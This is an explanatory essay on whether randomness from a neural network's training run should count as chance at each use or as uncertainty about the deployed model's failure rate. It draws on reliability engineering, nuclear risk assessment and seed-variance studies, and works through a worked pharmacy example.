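# Training-run randomness in AI risk models: uncertainty about which model was deployed, or chance at each use?

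## What is random when a trained model fails?

Training-run randomness is the chance involved in training a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the program does well on example data. Most training procedures make some choices at random. If a developer runs the same code on the same data again and changes only the seed (the number that starts the random-number generator), the result is a second model. It will resemble the first on average but differ in detail, and the two may fail at different rates.

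A risk model for an AI system calculates what can go wrong, how often and how badly, and it has to account for the randomness in training. It can treat that randomness as chance at each use, along with the chance of which question a user asks, or as uncertainty about which of the many models that training could have produced was deployed.

A *training recipe* is the code, data, architecture (the layout of the network) and settings that stay the same when a developer repeats training. A *training run* is one execution of the recipe, which produces one set of weights. The *run population* is the distribution of models that the recipe could produce. The *deployed model* is the set of weights in use, and a *sister run* is another run of the same recipe.

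Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses a language model to turn doctors' notes into dispensing instructions, and the model writes 50 mg where the note has 5 mg. Chance contributed to this failure when the developer trained the model months earlier, when this note arrived instead of some other, and when the software picked the words of the answer.

### The training run

The program draws the weights' starting values at random. It then works through the data in small batches, in shuffled order, and adjusts the weights after each batch. Many recipes also alter the examples at random, for example by flipping an image left to right, and many use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the result does not depend too heavily on any one part. Summers and Dinneen (2021) list all of these in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. The random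 choices come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands the seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers, so the same seed gives the same choices. It may not give the same model, however. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) states the usual condition that everything else in the environment must be the same too.

Fixing the random seed often does not make training repeatable on graphics processors (GPUs), which do most training. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 when calculated from left to right, because rounding removes the 1, but equals 1 if the subtraction is done first. Some GPU routines add partial sums as they arrive, and the order of arrival varies from run to run. Summers and Dinneen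 measured an output difference of 0.003 percent in one test of cuDNN, a widely used library of neural-network routines. Developers can remove this randomness only by switching off the nondeterministic routines, which reduced speed by about 15 percent in their case.

Training can amplify even a difference of that size. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier twice with every source of randomness held fixed, but in the second run they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the data, one network classified 30.85 percent of the test images correctly and the other 41.27 percent. By the end of training the accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.0 and 90.12 percent, but the weights were very different. Runs can also diverge without a deliberate change to a weight. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021)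 describes runs with all the seeded randomness removed. On ordinary processors they agreed exactly, but on GPUs the weights diverged within 100 steps.

Fixing one source of randomness therefore removes little of the variation between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) used separate seeds for the starting weights, the data order and the random alterations to the data. When training made only one pass through the data, varying just one of the three produced 60 to 75 percent of the variance in accuracy that came from varying all of them. How much failure rates vary between runs that differ only in their seeds is a separate empirical question.

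Developers can remove hardware noise if they are willing to do the engineering work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes deterministic arithmetic routines for both training and serving, with little loss of speed. On such a system, the seed fully determines the weights for a given recipe. The run is then repeatable, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary. Nobody picks seed 17 over 18 for reasons related to drug doses, yet 18 would have produced a model with its own pattern of errors. From here on, "seed" means everything that differs between runs of one recipe, including hardware noise.

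When training ends, the developer saves the weights to a file, and every request from the pharmacy uses that file or an exact copy. Ordinary use does not change the weights. If the developer later trains the model further and swaps in the result, the pharmacy has a different model with its own failure rate.

### The input and the output

The note that led to the wrong dose was one of thousands the model might have received. Each *use* of the model consists of one input and one output, which reliability engineers call a demand. The *operating profile* is the distribution of inputs the model receives in service, such as the proportions of repeat prescriptions, blurred scans and rare drugs. Risk models commonly treat each input as an independent draw from this profile, which is a simplification because notes from one ward on one day tend to resemble each other.

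The output can vary even when the weights and the input do not. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. For each possible next token i the network computes a score, z(i), and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum over all tokens j.

T is the *temperature*, a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose the fatal note has only two possible continuations, "5" and "50", and "5" scores higher by 4. The probability of the wrong dose is then 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.018, at T = 1 and about 0.0003 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the pharmacy would get "5" every time. *Sampling randomness* is the chance involved in drawing a token when the weights and input are fixed.

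Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove randomness from a model's output. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on traffic and can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore how the results are rounded. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that if two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and all the text from that token on may diverge. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation at temperature zero to batch size. Using routines whose results do not depend on batch size, the company got identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, though more slowly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) also found identical results when the hardware, software and number format were fixed.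 The contents of other requests in the batch did not affect the results, although the number of requests could.

Traffic changes from one request to the next, so the variation it causes belongs with sampling randomness. Hardware is different, because an operator chooses it once and then keeps to it. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements on one model of 7 billion weights in which batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation together changed accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Anyone reporting a failure rate therefore needs to state the serving set-up as well as the temperature.

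### From one input to a failure rate

Write w for the weights of one particular model. Let q(x) be the probability that this model fails on input x, where the only chance left is sampling randomness. For the note above at T = 1, q(x) is 0.018. The *failure rate* θ is the average of q(x) over the operating profile:

θ(w) = Σ P(x) · q(x), with the sum over all inputs x,

where P(x) is the share of uses on which input x turns up. It is also the long-run share of uses on which this model fails, provided the profile and the sampling settings stay the same. Machine learning has a close relative of this quantity. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, define the risk of a model as its expected loss over the distribution of the data. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, that is a failure rate; θ only adds the average over the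 draw of the output.

Suppose 2 percent of the notes are like the one that went wrong, each with q(x) = 0.018, and the model never fails on the rest. Then θ = 0.02 × 0.018 = 0.00036. Now suppose another training run, with the same recipe, notes and temperature, produces a model whose scores for these notes put "50" ahead by 1 instead of behind. Then q(x) is about 0.73 for these notes and θ is about 0.015, roughly forty times as high.

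Each of these rates is a constant. The pharmacy's model has a failure rate of 0.00036 whether or not anybody has measured it, and the rate stays the same from one use to the next because each use brings a new note and a new draw of tokens but not new weights. θ is random only when considered from before the training run, when the weights are not yet determined. The weights are then a random variable, W, so θ(W) is a random variable too. Its distribution over the run population is the *run-to-run spread*, and its mean, E[θ(W)], is the probability that a model newly trained from the recipe fails on a single use.

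Models with the same θ can distribute their failures differently across inputs. A model that fails with probability 0.001 on each input has θ = 0.001, and so does a model that always fails on one input in a thousand and never on the others. With greedy decoding (temperature zero) and repeatable arithmetic, every model either always fails or never fails on a given input, so q(x) is 0 or 1 and θ is the share of the profile on which the model fails.

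### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Risk analysts use different terms for uncertainty about a fresh draw and uncertainty about an unknown constant. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US nuclear regulator, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call uncertainty *aleatory* when it comes from the random nature of events such as component failures, and *epistemic* when it comes from gaps in what the analysts know. In one simple model they describe, a component fails at random moments but at a constant rate. Uncertainty about when it fails is aleatory, while uncertainty about the rate is epistemic. Analysts have to estimate the rate, often from scarce data, and they express their uncertainty about it as a distribution of degrees of belief.

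Papers disagree somewhat about what separates aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito et al., 2026) treats aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure under study that no amount of data will reduce, and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) instead makes the distinction depend on the modeller, calling uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk et al., 2023) makes a similar point with a die roll, which is pure chance to someone who has measured nothing but predictable to someone who has measured every relevant physical quantity.

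The modeller's version is more workable for software. Deterministic algorithms produce the seeded training choices and usually the sampled tokens too, so there is almost no inherent randomness to find in them. A risk model needs a narrower distinction between aleatory uncertainty, which the risk model treats as chance drawn afresh at each event, and epistemic uncertainty, which concerns a fixed but unknown fact and can be reduced by evidence. On these definitions, the draws of the input and the output are aleatory, and the case for treating the training run as epistemic rests on the weights staying fixed once the trained model is in service.

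Both kinds of uncertainty can appear in one calculation. Li and colleagues consider a structure whose strength has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, under a load with mean 20 and standard deviation 4. If the engineer knows those four numbers exactly, the probability of failure is a single number, 0.0027. If the engineer has only estimates of them, the probability of failure is itself uncertain. One way to handle this is a two-layer model, with chance in the inner layer and ignorance about the parameters in the outer layer.

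The distinction between frequency and probability is an old one in risk analysis. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought the long dispute over the meaning of probability was mostly two camps using one word for two things, so they gave each its own name. A *frequency* is the outcome of repeated trials, which could in principle be measured, and a *probability* is a degree of confidence. In their coin example, a single number gives the probability of heads on the next toss, but the answer to what share of 10,000 tosses will be heads is a curve showing the degree of confidence in each possible frequency. They called this a *probability of frequency*. The mean of the curve is the probability of heads on the next toss, but the curve can't be reconstructed from its mean.

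For a deployed model the frequency is θ, and the curve p(θ) sets out what somebody knows about it. The probability of failure on the next use is then

Pr(failure) = ∫ θ · p(θ) dθ.

Kaplan and Garrick also described something very like the run population. They proposed a "population variability curve" to show how the rate of the same mishap varies from one power plant to another. This variation is a matter of frequency, because one could count the mishaps at each plant, just as one could train a thousand sister runs and test them. When an analyst uses the same curve as the starting point for estimating the rate at one particular plant, the curve represents the analyst's uncertainty about that rate.

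In machine learning, "aleatory" (usually spelled "aleatoric" in that field) and "epistemic" usually describe uncertainty about a single prediction. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance that remains in an outcome once the inputs are known, and count all other uncertainty as epistemic. One of their examples is a physician who wants to know whether a given patient is likely to have sepsis. In the pharmacy, the equivalent would be doubt about the right dose for one illegible note. Uncertainty about θ is different, because a pharmacist with years of logs could know θ to two digits and still be unable to tell whether the next answer is wrong. A model can also assign high probability to every answer it gives when nobody has any idea of its θ.

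### A running example

An invented recipe with only two possible results makes the arithmetic easy to follow. With probability 0.9 a run of this recipe gives a good model, with θ = 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 uses. With probability 0.1 it gives a bad one, with θ = 0.01, or one failure in 100. The developer trains once, does not find out which of the two came out, and deploys it. The mean failure rate over the run population is

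0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001009,

or roughly one failure in a thousand uses. No model that the recipe can produce has that rate. The good model fails about a hundred times less often, and the bad one about ten times more often. A different recipe, every run of which gave a model with θ = 0.001009, would have exactly the same mean, but its probability-of-frequency curve would be a single spike where this one has two.

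## Why treat training randomness as uncertainty about which model is deployed?

In the running example, the first recipe produces a bad model in one training run out of ten and a good model in the rest. A pharmacy with a model from this mixed recipe does not know which kind it has. The argument for calling that doubt epistemic starts with when chance acts.

### One draw, shared by every use

Training sets the model's weights once, and every later use runs on the same weights. A risk model that gives each use its own 10 percent chance of a bad model would fit a service in which the developer trained a new model for each note.

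Because the weights stay the same, every use shares the result of the draw. Suppose the pharmacy's first note produces a wrong dose. A bad model is a thousand times more likely than a good one to have done this. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability that the pharmacy has a bad model goes from 0.1 to

0.1 × 0.01 / 0.001009 ≈ 0.991.

The probability that the next note fails also rises, from 0.001009 to about 0.0099, because the first failure is evidence about the weights that will handle the next note, not because it causes anything. In the service that trains a new model for each note, the probability for the second note would still be 0.001009. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen similarly warn structural engineers that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another, and that an analyst who misclassifies that uncertainty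 may overlook the dependence.

The pharmacy can also learn about its model before any failure occurs, by testing it. Suppose it runs 300 past notes, drawn from its usual mix, through the model and finds no errors. A good model would pass this test with probability 0.997 and a bad one with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. The probability that the model is bad therefore drops from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent, and the probability of failure on the next use drops from 0.001009 to about 0.000064. These probabilities change because the pharmacy has learned more about the same model, so the uncertainty meets Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's criterion for being epistemic, which is that the modeller sees a way to reduce it.

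Their criterion is awkward to apply to very reliable models. Telling a failure rate of one in a billion from one in ten billion would take billions of test cases. Taken literally, the criterion would require a modeller who sees no prospect of running them to call the uncertainty aleatory. Yet all the uses would still share one set of weights, so a bad set would affect every use. For a risk model, this sharing is probably a better basis for the label than the prospect of reducing the uncertainty, because it follows from how the service works, while that prospect depends on the test budget.

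A model's failure rate θ can change even when its weights are fixed. If the hospital opens a children's ward, the mix of notes changes, and θ changes with it. But that change comes from the inputs, and it would also affect a model from any sister run deployed at the same hospital.

### Probabilities for deterministic software

Engineers faced a similar problem with ordinary programs, which have no training run and usually no sampling. Such a program produces the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same state, so it is not obvious what a failure probability of 0.001 could mean.

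The question became practical when nuclear power plants began to replace analogue control systems with digital ones. Analysts of plant safety use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure probabilities of components into the probability of an accident, and they had no agreed way to include software. In 2008 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to gather specialists in software reliability and risk assessment and find a "philosophical basis" for including it. The NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013) reports that the experts considered software failure "basically a deterministic process" and held that probabilities apply because nobody can account for all the variables behind it. They also agreed that software does fail, that analysts may treat its failures probabilistically,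 and that software failure rates are meaningful and have a place in reliability models of digital systems.

The Brookhaven team defined a software failure as the triggering of a fault that entered the program during development. A trained model can fail in much the same way. The tendency to write 50 for 5 is in the weights from the day of release, and an input that arrives in service triggers it. The workshop's phrase about incomplete knowledge covers ignorance of both the faults and the triggers. So the workshop supports giving a failure probability to a fixed program, but it does not settle how a risk model should divide the uncertainty between the program and its inputs.

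The team's own plan did make such a division. They proposed to estimate how many defects a program was likely to contain from the quality of the development work, turn that estimate into a distribution for its failure probability, and then update the distribution with tests under simulated reactor conditions. This treats the program as a fixed object with an unknown failure probability.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already expressed the division mathematically. They wanted to know whether several independently written programs that vote on the answer are more reliable than one program alone, which required a way to describe programs that nobody had written yet. They treated a program as a random draw from the work of a population of programmers, all writing to the same specification. The population could be real or conceptual,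 with a conceptual population representing what many repetitions of the experiment would produce.

For one particular program, let v(x) be 1 if the output on input x is wrong and 0 if it is right. With a sum in place of their integral, the probability that this program fails on a use is

Σ P(x) · v(x),

which is θ for a program without sampling randomness. Now let s(x) be the share of the possible programs that fail on x. The mean failure probability over the population is

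Σ P(x) · s(x),

which corresponds to E[θ(W)] for a training recipe. Suppose the programs handle dates spread evenly over the calendar, and one programmer in five forgets about 29 February, which comes round once in 1,461 days. Then s(x) is 0.2 for that date and 0 for all others, and the population mean is 0.2/1,461, or about 0.00014. No actual program has that failure probability. It is 0 for the programs whose authors remembered and about 0.00068 for the others.

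Eckhardt and Lee compare these two quantities to the reliability of one hardware device and the average reliability of devices of its type. They observe that people want a prediction for the device they have, but usually base it on tests of other devices. Eckhardt and Lee used the population average. They were mainly interested in how well voting works over the long term, and they found no way to simplify the mathematics for a particular set of programs.

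This scheme suits neural networks better than hand-written programs. A population of programmers is hard to define, and few organisations could hire a thousand of them to write the same program. A training recipe defines its run population exactly, and the developer can sample another run by changing the seed, though this is very expensive for a large model.

### How machine-learning papers classify it

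Several papers on uncertainty in neural networks treat the training seed as a source of epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) attributes epistemic uncertainty to the limits of the chosen type of model, the particular training sample, and "procedural variability", which covers random starting weights and the rest of the training procedure. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) adds that procedural variability would remain even with infinite training data, and that an idealised average over many runs removes it.

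This matters because people often explain epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data would remove. More test results would show whether the pharmacy has a good model or a bad one, but more training data might not. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review of the competing definitions, cites a view on which all epistemic uncertainty must vanish as the sample grows without limit. Seed randomness can fail this requirement if "sample" means the training set, but meets it if "sample" means the record of the deployed model's answers, because the observed share of failures converges to θ.

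The same review describes a dispute over a learner who has narrowed the possibilities to two models that make opposite predictions. Researchers who count the remaining candidates consider this learner nearly certain, while those who measure how much the candidates disagree consider the uncertainty as large as it can be. The running example also has only two candidates, but their failure rates differ a thousandfold, so counting them would badly understate the uncertainty about risk.

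Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a formula that measures disagreement between runs. They write a trained model's prediction as p(D, s), a deterministic function of the training data D and the seed s. For a set of sister runs, the part of the uncertainty that comes from the seed is

H(E[p(D, s)]) − E[H(p(D, s))],

where E is the average over seeds and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Suppose six of ten sister runs are certain that a note calls for 5 mg and the other four are certain that it calls for 50 mg. The averaged prediction is 60–40, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and each run's own prediction has an entropy of zero. The difference, 0.97 bits, is how much an observer would learn about the answer by finding out which run is in service. If instead all ten runs predicted 60–40, the difference would be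 zero, and identifying the run would be no help.

In Jain and Bates's experiments on several classification tasks, the seed contributed more uncertainty than randomly reweighting the training data did. *Position* (2025), which argues that current methods capture only part of epistemic uncertainty, likewise found that procedural uncertainty dominated across most of the input range in one experiment. Both papers give good reason to count the seed as epistemic, but they study uncertainty about single predictions and do not show how much θ varies from run to run.

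Other researchers use the opposite label, aleatoric. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, repeated each of their experiments with 100 seeds. They write that a model's performance can be interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty because it arises from inherently random effects in training and use. They add that the field has in effect treated it this way, since they found papers that observe the variation but none that try to reduce it. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, call the variance from retraining on different samples of data aleatoric, and mention the variance from different seeds alongside it. They use the word broadly, for anything that is random in itself or that a system could not reasonably try to model.

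The usual practice in nuclear risk assessment also favours the aleatory label. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, describe how analysts interpret the probability that a component fails when called upon. Analysts imagine a large population of equivalent components, each facing many equivalent demands, and take the fraction that fail. This makes differences between nominally identical components part of the chance of failure. Applied to a trained model, the practice gives E[θ(W)], which averages out the run-to-run spread.

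Much of this disagreement comes from the word "model". When Coakley and Gundersen write that performance is a distribution, they are describing a recipe, meaning an architecture and a way of training it. Training runs that follow the same recipe can produce models with different failure rates, but each saved file of weights has only one. Averaging over a population works well enough for a plant with hundreds of similar valves, each of which opens a few times a year until somebody replaces it, because good and bad valves offset each other. But a language model from a single training run may answer millions of requests, with no models from other runs to offset its failures.

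Coakley and Gundersen also see no reason in principle why researchers could not reduce the variation. This does not by itself make the variation epistemic, because there are two ways to reduce it. A developer can change the recipe so that its runs differ less, as a factory might tighten its tolerances, and this would work even on variation that everyone agrees is chance. Or a developer can test the model and learn which sort it is without changing the recipe, and only this possibility of learning is a reason to call the uncertainty epistemic.

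### Does the label change any decision?

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty takes a lot of work. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviewed guidance that required earthquake-hazard studies to separate them, and concluded that handling uncertainty would take up much if not most of the effort in any study that followed it. If decisions were the same under either label, analysts could skip the separation.

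Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), tested this on a weld in the cooling system of a nuclear reactor. Cracks can start in such a weld and grow through the pipe wall, and the PNNL team calculated the pressure at which the weld would burst after 60 years. The uncertain inputs included the stress that welding leaves in the metal and the rate at which cracks grow. The team labeled the inputs aleatory or epistemic in eight ways and ran the calculation for each. One case made all the main inputs aleatory, another made them all epistemic, and five changed the labels of one or a few inputs. In these seven cases, each input kept the same probability distribution, so only its label changed. In the eighth, two inputs were aleatory, but the parameters of their distributions were uncertain.

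The calculation used two nested loops. The outer loop drew values for the epistemic inputs 3,000 times, and for each draw the inner loop drew values for the aleatory inputs 3,000 times. Each assignment therefore produced nine million burst pressures.

When Unwin and colleagues pooled all nine million, the labels made practically no difference to the distribution. They then averaged the pressures within each pass of the inner loop and calculated the pressure that the resulting 3,000 averages exceed with 95 percent probability. This figure, on which a cautious engineer might base a decision, differed by more than 30 megapascals between assignments, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals. The curves fell into two groups, depending mainly on the label for the stress left by welding. Other summaries also varied with the labels. The team had hoped that a low percentile might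 be stable, but about 17 percent of the calculated pressures were zero because a crack had gone through the wall, which made the lowest percentiles hard to compare. Somewhat higher percentiles agreed better, but not well enough for the team to call them robust.

They concluded that insights for decisions are generally unlikely to hold once inputs are relabelled, and that anyone who believes in the distinction needs a more consistent and defensible basis for applying it. The evidence comes from one simplified model of one weld, and many of the input ranges were stand-ins, set at 10 percent either side of a published value. We can therefore learn little about real welds from the 30-megapascal figure. The general pattern is easier to trust, because pooling discards the labels by construction, while the other summaries depend on which inputs go in which loop.

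The running example shows the same pattern. The probability of failure on the next use is 0.001009 under either label. Now suppose the hospital will accept a model only if it is at least 95 percent sure that θ is below 0.002. An analyst who puts the training run in the inner loop gets a failure rate of 0.001009, with no uncertainty around it, and approves the model. An analyst who puts it in the outer loop finds a 10 percent chance that θ is 0.01, five times the limit, and rejects the model. The 300 clean tests would cut that chance to about 0.5 percent, and the second analyst would then approve the model too.

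Someone who needs only the probability that the next use fails, and who doesn't plan to test the model, can safely ignore the label and use the mean. Li and colleagues warn that blending the two kinds of uncertainty can bias an analysis, but they accept that an analyst may replace the outer layer with its mean once enough data have made it narrow. The outer layer is still far from narrow for an untested model from the mixed recipe.

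### When the draw is repeated or still to come

Some objections to the epistemic label concern a quantity other than the deployed model's failure rate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) is useful here because it starts from a decision, in which someone takes an action a without knowing some quantity z and incurs a loss ℓ(a, z). The analyst therefore has to specify z. For the pharmacy, z is the failure rate of the model on its server. For a developer about to start training, z is the failure rate of the next run. For a researcher comparing recipes, z is the distribution of θ over the run population, or its mean.

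Before the training run, the developer of the mixed recipe faces a 10 percent chance of a bad model, and no test can reveal the outcome because the model does not exist yet. For the next run, then, training randomness is aleatory. Any doubt about whether the true share of bad runs is 10 percent or 20 percent is epistemic, since more runs would reduce it. When training ends, the remaining doubt about this model becomes epistemic too, because the developer can now test the model. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* recounts that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen allow for such a change and write of aleatory uncertainty that "transforms" into epistemic.

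The boundary between chance and epistemic uncertainty is less sharp than this suggests. Once the developer has set the random seed, the result is already fixed if the hardware is fully deterministic, so one could call the uncertainty epistemic even though nobody has computed the result. But only the training run is likely to reveal how the model will turn out, so a planner loses nothing by treating it as chance until then.

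A service that retrains regularly makes a new random draw each time it replaces its model. Suppose the pharmacy gets a new model from the mixed recipe every month for three years. The expected number of months with a bad model is 3.6, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁶, or about 98 percent. If the pharmacy had kept one model throughout, the expected number would also be 3.6, but it would come from a 10 percent chance that all 36 months are bad. With monthly retraining, model quality varies by chance from month to month, but within a month every use still shares one set of weights, and tests can still reveal its quality. Real retraining is seldom this simple, because developers often add new data, which changes the recipe, or continue from the old weights, so that successive models resemble each other more than models from independent runs would.

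Another possible design keeps several separately trained models in service and sends each request to one of them at random. The choice of model is then a fresh draw at each use, but the models themselves do not change. If the pharmacy routes its notes evenly among ten models from the mixed recipe, the service's failure rate is the average of their ten failure rates, which is fixed but unknown. The probability that all ten are good is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The probability that exactly one is bad is about 39 percent, and the service then fails at a rate of 0.001009. With two or more bad models, the rate is higher. Routing narrows the uncertainty about the service's failure rate but does not turn it into chance at each use. Training randomness would be fully aleatory only if each request went to a new model. If the router always sends a given ward's requests to the same model, that ward's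 failure rate is that of its one model.

The remaining objection is that uncertainty about "which model" was deployed should disappear once the developer looks up the seed. But the developer can read the seed in the training log, and even inspect every weight in the file, and still not know whether the failure rate is 0.00001 or 0.01. This counts against the wording more than against the classification, because the unknown fact is the value of θ for these weights. The seed would reveal that value only to someone with a table of seeds and failure rates, and making the table would mean training and testing every model in it. Because seed numbers have no known connection with errors, learning that the seed was 17 leaves the probability of a bad model at 10 percent.

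We can be uncertain about θ even though the file determines it. With the complete weights, the operating profile and unlimited computing power, one could calculate θ exactly, but for a neural network, testing is usually the practical way to find out. Similarly, the millionth digit of π is fixed by definition, but few people know it, and it is reasonable to give each possible digit a probability of one in ten until somebody works it out. The Brookhaven experts used the same reasoning when they gave probabilities to deterministic programs.

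The right treatment therefore depends on the service and on the quantity that somebody needs to know:

| Situation | Quantity to estimate | Treatment of training randomness |
|---|---|---|
| One trained model stays in service | θ of that model | Epistemic, shared by all uses |
| A developer is about to train | θ of the next run | Aleatory until the run ends, then epistemic |
| A researcher compares recipes | Distribution of θ over the run population | Aleatory, with epistemic uncertainty about the distribution itself |
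| A service gets a newly trained model each month | Failures over several years | Aleatory between months, epistemic within a month |
| A router picks among ten trained models at random | Average θ of the ten | Epistemic, though the choice of model is aleatory |
| A service trains a new model for every request | E[θ(W)] | Aleatory |

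## How much do models from the same training recipe differ?

The mixed recipe, whose bad runs fail a thousand times as often as its good ones, is a made-up example. To measure how much real runs differ, researchers repeat a recipe with different seeds and score each model. Most use average performance, such as the share of images a model labels correctly, which treats all errors alike. In the pharmacy, a misspelt word that any pharmacist would catch counts as much towards the average as a tenfold overdose, and overdoses may be too rare to change it noticeably.

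### One hundred seeds per recipe

Coakley and Gundersen covered an unusually wide range of recipes in 186 experiments, each with 100 seeds, for a total of 18,600 training runs. In 28 experiments the models classified images, and in the other 158 they forecast time series such as road traffic, weather and the temperatures of electricity transformers. The software used deterministic arithmetic, so the runs within an experiment differed only in their seeds. Coakley and Gundersen scored the image classifiers by accuracy and the forecasting models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the forecast and the true value.

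Coakley and Gundersen tested 122 of the resulting distributions against the normal distribution (the bell curve), and 71 did not fit: 59 of 94 in forecasting and 12 of 28 in image classification. Most of the image-classification distributions that did not fit were only mildly non-normal. After correcting for the number of tests, they found evidence that distributions are usually non-normal only in forecasting.

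Estimating how bad an unlucky run can be requires knowing the shape of the distribution. Coakley and Gundersen counted a run as an outlier if its distance from the middle half of the runs was more than 1.5 times the width of that half. A normal distribution would put about 0.35 runs per 100 that far out on the bad side. The image classifiers averaged 1.0 such runs per 100, and the forecasting models averaged 2.83. An analyst who fitted a normal distribution to the forecasting results would therefore expect far too few bad runs.

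An outlier in this sense is bad only relative to other runs of the same recipe, and some recipes vary so little that it would hardly matter. On one set of electrical transformer temperatures, the errors of 100 runs of NLinear, a simple linear forecaster, were within 0.0008 of one another, with a mean of 0.392. The errors of Autoformer, a much larger model, spanned 0.27, with a mean of 0.511. Part of that spread came from training for too long. Autoformer did best after a single pass through the data, when its errors spanned 0.088, so stopping there would have cut the spread by two thirds. Too little training can also increase the spread. The accuracies of ResNet20, a small image classifier, spanned 11 percentage points after 10 passes through the data and 1.2 points after 200.

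These figures all measure average performance. A grid operator cannot work out from an average forecasting error how often a forecast will be wrong enough to cause a power cut.

### Runs that collapse

A study of underground navigation comes closer to a safety application. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to locate a person in a mine from a smartphone's readings of small distortions in the earth's magnetic field. At their main site, an old silver mine in Germany, a model had to choose among 95 answers, most of which combined a stretch of gallery about 25 metres long with a walking direction. They scored the models by precision, which is the share of a model's reports of a location that are correct, averaged over the locations. They preferred precision to other scores because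 a wrongly reported location could misdirect somebody underground. It is still an average over the whole mine, but each error it counts would matter to a user.

Platte and colleagues repeated eight training set-ups between 9 and 299 times each. Most gave nearly the same result every time. The set-up repeated 299 times had a median precision of 0.953, and 95 percent of its runs scored at least 0.949.

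In another set-up, by contrast, the model collapsed during training in 34 of 77 runs and afterwards named the same location whatever the input. Those runs had a precision of 0.0003, compared with about 0.01 for random guessing. The other 43 runs scored between 0.067 and 0.746. The mean over all 77 runs was 0.325, far above guessing, and the set-up passed a statistical test of its mean with a p-value of about 10⁻¹³. Yet only about 5 percent of the runs scored between 0.05 and 0.4, the range that contains the mean. Somebody who trained this model once and deployed it would have had a 44 percent chance of deploying a collapsed model.

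Like the mixed recipe, this real recipe has two kinds of result. But a model that always gives the same answer would fail its first few tests, and the developer would train another. Such a collapse is dangerous mainly to someone who judges the recipe by its mean and never tests the model.

A milder weakness is harder to notice. Platte and colleagues trained another set-up 282 times. Nearly all the runs had a precision near 0.94, but eight scored only about 0.7, which is high enough to pass for a success. The team bases its decisions on the score that 95 percent of runs exceed. That score was 0.932 and did not reveal the weak runs, because they made up only 2.8 percent of the total. A developer who repeated the training 20 times would have had a 56 percent chance of getting no weak runs. The team had earlier recorded a run of this set-up as the best result in one stage of its study, and that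 run turned out to be a weak one.

Two details make this second case less certain. The training logs do not record which data the team had held out for testing in this batch. When the team tested the same models on recordings made 34 months later, the weak runs did no worse than the rest. The difference between the two groups may therefore be a poor predictor of how the models would perform in service.

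### How much of the spread is test-set noise?

In 2023 Keller Jordan argued in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that most of the variation researchers saw between runs came from their test sets. A test set of 10,000 images will happen to include more of one model's errors than another's, so two equally accurate models can get different scores.

Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He split the test images in half and found that the quarter of the runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Models that were truly better should have kept more of their lead. After subtracting the variance expected from a test set of this size,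 he estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.033 points. The estimate was almost the same for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

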